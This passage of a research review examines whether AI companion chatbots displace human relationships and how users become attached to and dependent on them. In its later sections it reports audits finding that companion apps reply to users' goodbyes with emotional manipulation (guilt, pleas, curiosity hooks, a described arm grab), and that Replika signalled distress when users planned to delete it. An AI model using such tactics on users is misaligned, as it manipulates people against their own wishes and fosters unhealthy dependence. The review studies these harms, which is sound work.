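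The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones, though this benefit shrank over the month. Social health, measured by combining loneliness with contact with family and friends, did not differ detectably between the two groups. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warm versions, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. That range is narrow enough that a warm chatbot is unlikely to have harmed people's social lives much more than a cold one within a month. But both groups were talking to a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have fared without one.

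People with the warm versions did become more attached to the chatbot. They felt sadder about parting from it, by about six points on a 100-point scale, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A person can therefore start to become attached to a chatbot while seeing friends as much as before, which a study that measures only contact would miss.

### Two years of Reddit posts

All of these trials lasted a month or less, and the researchers chose who took part. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who had started using Replika on their own. The team searched a Reddit forum about Replika for people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

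For comparison, the researchers collected posts by people in forums about other chatbots such as ChatGPT, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. These groups already differed from Replika users, so the researchers had to find members who resembled them. They estimated the probability that each person would be a Replika user from that person's earlier posts, taking into account how often the person posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress. They then grouped people into narrow bands of probability and compared those within the same band. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group.

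Next, they compared how much each group had changed:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (matched users after − before)

If the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among matched users, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. Software that the team had trained on forums about loneliness and mental health classified the posts. The actual estimates, in percentage points, were:

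| Share of posts expressing | Against users of other chatbots | Against voice assistant users | Against people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are significant, and they are consistent across three quite different comparison groups. Other results were mixed. Replika users came to reply less to other people's posts, relative to how often they started discussions, when compared with the two groups interested in technology, but there was no significant change compared with people who did not post about AI. Replika users also wrote more about people and relationships, but some of those people may have been chatbots, since users often refer to their Replika as "she".

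### What matching can't remove

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as one of the first causal, long-term examinations of its kind, but Yuan and colleagues write that the design cannot establish true causality. They are right, because matching users balances only the differences that show up in their earlier posts. If a man's wife leaves him in March and he joins a Replika forum in April, his posts from the previous year may look like anyone else's. His later posts will express more loneliness than those of his matches, and the separation could account for the whole difference. Such cases are likely, since interviewees often reported turning to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup.

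Some people may also have used Replika for years before they first posted about it, and may have joined the forum because something had gone wrong. In early 2023, near the start of the period studied, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users. And people who join a forum about companionship have more occasion to write about being lonely, even if they feel no lonelier than before.

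Most importantly for the question of displacement, the posts don't record how often people saw their friends. The evidence on that comes from interviews with 18 users of AI companions, and it is mixed. One man used a fictional character to rehearse a conversation with a friend when they had run out of things to say to each other. One woman said she no longer saw the need for a social circle because Replika was enough. She said she had tried to put people first but ended up in bed chatting with Replika.

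The researchers' best-known claim, drawn from such accounts, is that dealing with real people starts to feel like more effort by comparison with a companion that is always available and needs nothing in return. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI companions' support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that over time, people stop reaching out. Eighteen interviews can suggest that people's feelings and behavior change in these ways, but can't show how common either change is.

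### Do friends start to feel like hard work?

Experiments support the first part but so far not the second. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people described a personal problem and named a friend or relative they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one, meaning one that readily affirms what its users think. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

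That second result looks like small-scale displacement, since a person who has talked enough may not phone a sister that evening. But the experiment measured only expectations. To see what happened over time, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as whether to end a friendship.

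People who had the sycophantic chatbot spent just as much time with other people as those who had the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social lives at the end (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their lower satisfaction seems to have come from comparing other people with the AI. Users of the neutral chatbot felt distinctly better understood by other people than by the AI, while users of the sycophantic one felt almost as well understood by the AI as by other people.

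Easy support can make human company seem like more effort and a bit less rewarding within three weeks, though people go on seeing each other. People who enjoy their friends' company less may eventually see them less often, and three weeks may be too short to show this. But people keep up friendships out of loyalty or habit, or because their friends phone them. The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, which is slight evidence against the idea that AI mainly draws away those who are already isolated.

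### A year on Character.AI

One longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did measure time with people. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people.

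People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and by then they also used chatbots more for company and confided in them more. Some of this use for company may therefore have begun as entertainment.

The evidence that chatbots replaced time with people is weaker, because the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey. A woman who chatted a lot and saw few people in 2026 may have seen as few in 2025, before she confided in a chatbot. The link was also modest. People one standard deviation above average in intensity of use were only 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people.

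Dropout is another problem. Most of the original participants did not return, many because they had left the platform used for recruitment. Heavy users were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. If contented heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the results would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only as far as the data from the first survey allowed.

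### Taking AI away

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues published the best experimental evidence so far that AI reduces contact with people. In their experiment, described earlier, a browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services for 625 ChatGPT users. Those blocked for two weeks became less lonely than those blocked for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also had more frequent contact in person (0.18) and felt they had more social support (0.10). They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the fortnight.

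The displacement came mostly from practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' conversations with ChatGPT, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. When they went without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. People seem to lose some contact with others when they no longer need to ask them things, even if they never treat a chatbot as a friend. The principle of functional similarity would predict this if asking a colleague for help and asking ChatGPT serve the same need.

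As with the block on mobile internet, participants' expectations may have affected their answers. A larger share of the one-day group dropped out before the end (26% compared with 14%). The reduction in loneliness was still there two weeks after everyone could use AI again. This could be because people had revived some friendships, but they also reported still using AI less.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, but the number of minutes they usually spent on it each day made no difference. The habit of asking other people may take months to fade, so a three-week study of new chatbot users would be too short to detect this.

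### Why the studies disagree

| Study | People | Length and amount of use | Comparison | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, about 5 minutes a day | Other modes and topics | No significant difference in socialising between conditions |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in social health |
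| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | A neutral chatbot | Equal time with people, but less satisfaction |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,984 | A year before and after, amount unknown | Matched Reddit users | More posts expressing loneliness |
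| Zhang and colleagues | 439 | About a year, users' own choice | Lighter users and people who had stopped | Less time with people among heavier users |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI | One day without AI | More contact in person, less loneliness |

The amount of use is probably the largest difference. Participants used Replika for ten minutes a day over 21 days, or three and a half hours in total. In Hall's month-long social media experiment, people spent almost two hours a day with close friends and family. Even if every minute with Replika had come out of that time, participants would have lost less than a tenth of it. Talking to a companion for two hours every evening could displace much more, but no trial has assigned people to that amount of use.

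The studies also cover different people. Guingrich and Graziano gave participants Replika whether or not they wanted it, and most stopped using it after the trial. The Reddit and Character.AI studies cover people who liked a companion enough to keep it or write about it. Both sets of results could be correct if companions harm those people but not the average new user. But people who choose a companion may be those whose social lives were already getting worse, in which case the companion may not have caused any harm.

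The choice of outcome also matters, because loneliness, satisfaction and hours with friends can change independently, as they did in the sycophancy experiment. Only some of the studies measured time or frequency of contact, and all of them relied on self-reports.

Taken together, the trials make it unlikely that light use of a companion for a few weeks reduces most people's contact with others by much. They don't rule out a gradual loss of contact among people who use one heavily for years, and the long-term studies give some reason to expect it. The most helpful experiment would be a repeat of Zhao and colleagues' with long-standing users of Replika or Character.AI, though it could still miss the loss of friendships that people can no longer revive.

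No study in the table gave people a companion because of a crisis. The wartime trials in Ukraine and Israel assigned chatbots as treatment for anxiety and distress, and their main results concern symptoms, not contact with friends. Trials in ordinary conditions may overstate how much contact a companion would displace during a lockdown, but they may also understate how hard the companion would be to give up. Guingrich and Graziano's participants could see their friends throughout the three weeks, which may be partly why so few kept using Replika. Someone who has spent three months alone in a flat, talking to a companion every night, might find it harder to give up once they can see friends again.

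## Where does the comparison fail because a companion answers and adapts?

The spring 2020 surge in play on Steam had ended by late June, and most of the harm the HomeNet team saw in its Pittsburgh families had faded by early 1998. If AI companions follow the same pattern, a habit that starts in a lockdown should mostly disappear afterwards, and people should regain the contact they lost. But earlier digital media mainly connected people to content or to each other, as *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) points out, while an AI companion simulates somebody who responds. That could make the habit last longer and do more harm, though some of the differences are smaller than they seem.

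### Nobody at the other end

The Pittsburgh families did better once their friends had email too, and people who played multiplayer games in lockdown could play with people they knew. Replika users wouldn't benefit in this way even if all their friends downloaded it, because each person would talk to a separate Replika and not to the others. A companion can help a friendship only indirectly, for example by letting someone rehearse a difficult conversation.

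There is a little evidence that design can achieve this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, describes a six-week study of a companion app for well-being. College students who used the app became less lonely than students who did not, and felt more connected to their university. But feeling more connected doesn't necessarily mean spending more time with people there, and the comparison group was given no alternative activity. The review also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions, but a third had chosen a companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

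Companions have also brought some people together by accident. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. In 18.6% of the posts, members offered each other support. One member with borderline personality disorder, who found talking to people exhausting, said chats with an AI left more energy for human friends.

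An assistant could also leave some questions for people to ask each other. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away for two weeks, 7.7% of participants' comments about their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another trial would have to test whether a chatbot that suggested asking a colleague would have the same effect.

The lack of another person does not by itself make a habit last. Single-player games, like AI companions, involve no other person, and they grew along with everything else during the surge on Steam, which later faded.

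### Replies and confidences

Attachment theory began as an explanation of the bond between infants and the people who look after them. De Freitas argues that people form the same kind of bond with AI companions, because users show all four of its usual signs:

| Sign of attachment | Meaning | Evidence among companion users |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Wanting to stay close | In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked |
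| Separation distress | Sadness and longing after an absence or loss | Grief after updates changed a companion |
| Safe haven | Turning to the companion for comfort | Temporary relief from loneliness |
| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore and pursue goals | Stronger connection to a university, though De Freitas calls this evidence the most tentative |

Users probably become attached to a companion largely by confiding in it. When a user types that the day went badly, a sympathetic reply arrives within seconds. That makes the next admission a little easier, and each admission gives the companion more to respond to. According to Laestadius and colleagues, Replika also sends messages about worries and hopes of its own, which encourages users to reveal more. They cite a study of an older chatbot, Mitsuku, whose users did not come to see it as a friend. Mitsuku was predictable, had no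 shared history with its users, and neither invited personal disclosures nor made any.

Kirk and colleagues tested part of this mechanism in a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British political issues. In the first week, the emotional group scored 7 points higher on reliance, on a 100-point scale, and 4 points higher on comfort with sharing personal information. By the fourth week, the gaps were 10 and 9 points. But the reliance score includes acting on the AI's advice, and people who discuss a quarrel with a sister have more advice to act on than people who discuss tax policy. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal prompts were associated with slightly less dependence, so personal topics may not increase it in every setting.

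At the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, they felt less understood by the AI but sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern researchers also find in addiction. However, the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad when something ends without being addicted to it.

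People also become attached to celebrities and television characters, who never answer them. De Freitas accepts this but argues that AI companions provoke an unusually strong version of the same response. A human friend can sympathise but is sometimes asleep or critical. A dog is reliably there and doesn't judge, but it can't discuss a problem such as a divorce. An AI companion appears to offer sympathy and conversation while being reliably available and non-judgemental.

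The best support for this comparison is a survey of 101 Replika users by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. On average, the users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. However, these users were recruited from Replika forums and felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. Their friendships may have been unusually weak, so the ranking may reflect their social lives as well as the app's appeal. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship.

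### A growing cost of leaving

A man who has talked to ChatGPT about his divorce every night for six months can open a rival chatbot in a minute, but he will have to explain the divorce again. Each conversation gives the companion more material for its later replies, and that history is of little use to him elsewhere, so he loses more by leaving the longer he has used it.

Users' accounts suggest they feel this loss. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described losing most of a chat to a glitch and wrote of the companion, "He has no memory left." Others save their conversations as documents or keep a written description of the companion's style so they can restore that style when it changes. Another user applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the version of ChatGPT that a companion had "lived" in.

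The experimental evidence is weaker. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI could access a participant's earlier chats, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. A month of short sessions adds up to at most three and a half hours of conversation, which may be too little history for anyone to miss. Still, the result suggests that memory doesn't attract people at first. If it matters, it probably does so later, by giving them a reason to stay.

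Video feeds and games adapt too. A feed adjusts to what someone likes to watch, and a player can spend hundreds of hours building up a character that exists in only one game. The difference from a feed is fairly clear, because a feed stores tastes that a rival service could infer again from the person's clicks, while a companion's history includes things the user may have told nobody else. The difference from a game is less clear, since losing a long-held character also means losing months of effort. But many games have an ending, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that could make companions harmful. The paper proposes hypotheses about harm and does not measure it.

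*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. It found that some people preserve a companion by writing instructions for its behaviour or by moving it to another platform. Leaving a company can therefore become easier while leaving the companion remains hard.

### Bonds that people did not look for

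Someone who downloads Replika usually knows what it is for. Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI started with something else. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used an AI model to classify the posts, and found that only 16.7% explained how a relationship had begun. The main routes were:

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Approximate number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for work or other tasks | 6.6% | 99 |
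| Looking for a relationship | 2.3% | 35 |
| Looking for entertainment | 1.8% | 27 |
| Curiosity | 1.5% | 23 |
| Loneliness | 1.2% | 18 |
| Looking for therapeutic support | 1.1% | 17 |
| Grief | 0.3% | 5 |
| Concerns about safety | 0.3% | 5 |

People described a bond they had not looked for in 10.2% of posts and one they had looked for in 6.5%. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%, although Replika's users have their own forums.

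These figures are rough because the researchers could collect only the forum's top-ranked posts, and a second AI model agreed only moderately with the first about how to classify them. Members often stressed that they had not been lonely or looking for love, but they may prefer to tell the story this way because it sounds more dignified than having been desperate. The posts with the most romantic beginnings may also be the most popular. Still, the stories are plausible, since people whom Kirk and colleagues assigned to a warm chatbot became more interested in AI companionship.

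Crises may lead people to AI partners more often than the posts suggest. Only about ten posts traced a relationship to grief or concerns about safety, but a crisis can also bring someone to a chatbot for a practical reason. After a flood, a woman might ask ChatGPT to explain her insurance policy. She mentions that she isn't sleeping, gets a kind reply, and comes back the next night without a practical question. If she later wrote about the relationship, a researcher would probably classify its origin as a practical task.

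This route from crisis to companionship is an inference from the forum's stories and the fact that disasters and job losses create a great deal of paperwork. No study described so far has tracked people as they moved from one to the other. How much the route matters depends on how many people go on from tasks to company. We can't estimate that number from the forum because it leaves out everyone who asked about insurance and then closed the app. The route would be the clearest case of a disruption creating companionship use in someone with no earlier habit. Even then, the woman may have had nobody to talk to before the flood, in which case the flood amplified an existing need.

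People also made friends through older media without looking for them. A boy who joined an online game to fight dragons could end up talking to the other players every evening. But those players were people, who might introduce him to their friends or eventually meet him.

### A companion that seems to need its user

Laestadius and colleagues found that some Replika users worried that the chatbot would miss them. People who watch too much television don't have this worry about the television. The researchers searched the forum r/Replika for words related to mental health, such as "lonely" and "depression", and analysed 582 relevant posts by 500 accounts from June 2017 to April 2021. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144.

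The researchers use "emotional dependence" for an excessive attachment that continues even when the person is unhappy with it or suffers harm. This is close to dependence as defined here, but it includes what they call role-taking, which ordinary measures of internet or gaming problems leave out. Role-taking means that users considered Replika's apparent needs and sometimes put them above their own.

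Replika's messages about feeling lonely or missing the user encouraged this. One person felt guilty about not chatting enough and pictured the Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told Replika about a plan to delete the app, and in its reply it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Some users with depression believed they had passed it on to their Replika. One felt extreme guilt for having "raised" a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it because the user considered it a best friend.

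These users mostly fit the idea of an existing need. Those who wrote about loneliness generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika, and from early 2020 some gave COVID-19 as a reason for seeking company. But loneliness is a better explanation for why they came than for why they stayed when the app made them miserable. To explain why they stayed, the researchers point to a combination of the user's needs, support that partly worked, and software that seemed to need support in return.

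The search selected people who wrote about mental health, and most posts describe only one point in time, but a survey of companion users over time offers some support. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that how much agency users saw in their companion was among the factors most strongly associated with the companion's psychological impact on them.

De Freitas proposes that a companion that seems needy engages its user's caregiving system, the motives that make people look after someone in distress. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons somebody who seems to be suffering. Companions could therefore also displace people by taking the care those people would have received. A widow who used to look after her husband might care for a chatbot instead of a neighbour, even if the chatbot gave her little comfort. This is a hypothesis, and virtual pets have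 made children feel guilty for decades without replacing their friends. But a virtual pet, unlike a companion, can't refer to the child's own troubles when it asks for attention.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Companies can decide how a companion treats someone who wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. They did so in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations on three systems, and in more than half of some very long ones. The researchers then had an AI model pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and read the replies:

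| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and its result shows that a companion can let people leave. We can't tell from the audit whether the other companies wanted these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy characters without being asked to, but a company could notice and stop this by auditing its own app.

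To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
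| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the companion exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five, but enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. In a sample of chats that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

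Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, and the plea was the least effective of the five tactics. This is a problem for the caregiving hypothesis, because De Freitas cites these tactics as direct evidence for it. But the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and a plea from a stranger is easier to ignore. If the hypothesis is right, the results should differ for people who have confided in a companion for a year.

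Staying an extra minute or so is also far from dependence. Television series use cliffhangers to keep people watching, and the hint about one more thing works in the same way. But unlike a series, a companion can respond at the moment a particular person tries to leave. In a further experiment, the plea and the grabbed arm made people more inclined to stop using an imaginary app, but the hint did not. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has the most to gain from the hint, which they resent least.

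### When a companion changes or disappears

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before answered, "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums from before and after that date:

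| Posts per day | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 60 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year doesn't explain the reaction. The reaction lasted for most of the month, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. Some of the extra posts probably came from people who rarely wrote in the forum but came to complain, so the figures reflect the forum's mood better than the average user's.

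Something similar happened to ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users. It ended developers' access to the model in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning.

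Many paying customers in the protest also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, a complaint they might also have made about a word processor. The posts came from only 381 accounts, out of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, and people who write under a protest hashtag have a reason to sound upset. De Freitas's review reports that the change to Replika provoked more sadness and signs of poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5. In both cases, these signs were more common among people who had described the chatbot as a partner.

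Outside influences on a human friendship usually come from family, work or other friends. The people Lee and colleagues studied found the changes that companies made to AI models more disruptive than anything from their own social circles or public opinion. Children can experience this too, and *AI Gossip* (2025) describes videos of distraught children mourning the loss of Moxie, an AI robot for five- to ten-year-olds. Companies could prepare users for such losses, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that no platform has deliberately designed an ending.

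### Distress as a measure of attachment

Suppose that 200 people in the invented town chat with a companion for 30 minutes a day, and the service fails for a week. If 190 of them watch television instead and ten can't sleep, those ten are the people to worry about, even though their downloads and minutes of use looked the same as everyone else's before the failure.

A withdrawal by a company also reaches people whom experiments with volunteers miss. When Replika changed its companions, nobody could decline to take part.

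Distress at a loss isn't always dependence, because people also get upset when a café they like closes. De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate attachment from ordinary disappointment by asking 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The scores are out of 100:

| Imagined loss | Disappointment | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 81 | 75 |
| Replika | 75 | 64 |
| Favourite brand | 64 | 47 |

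The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or a favourite game character. This supports the idea that they were attached to Replika as more than a useful product. However, the researchers recruited them through Replika's official channels, so they were probably among its keenest users, and devoted gamers might expect to mourn the game character more. People can also be wrong about how they would feel.

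In late 2020, Replika users lost free access to many features when the company moved them into its paid subscription. Laestadius and colleagues found more distress over this than over any other change in the period they studied. Several users who couldn't afford to pay posted that they were struggling, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. So some people had become dependent on Replika by the first winter of the pandemic. The posts don't show whether these users were among the half million people who downloaded it in April 2020 or had been talking to it since 2018. Replika's records could help answer that by showing whether people who joined during lockdown were more likely than others to pay to keep their companions.
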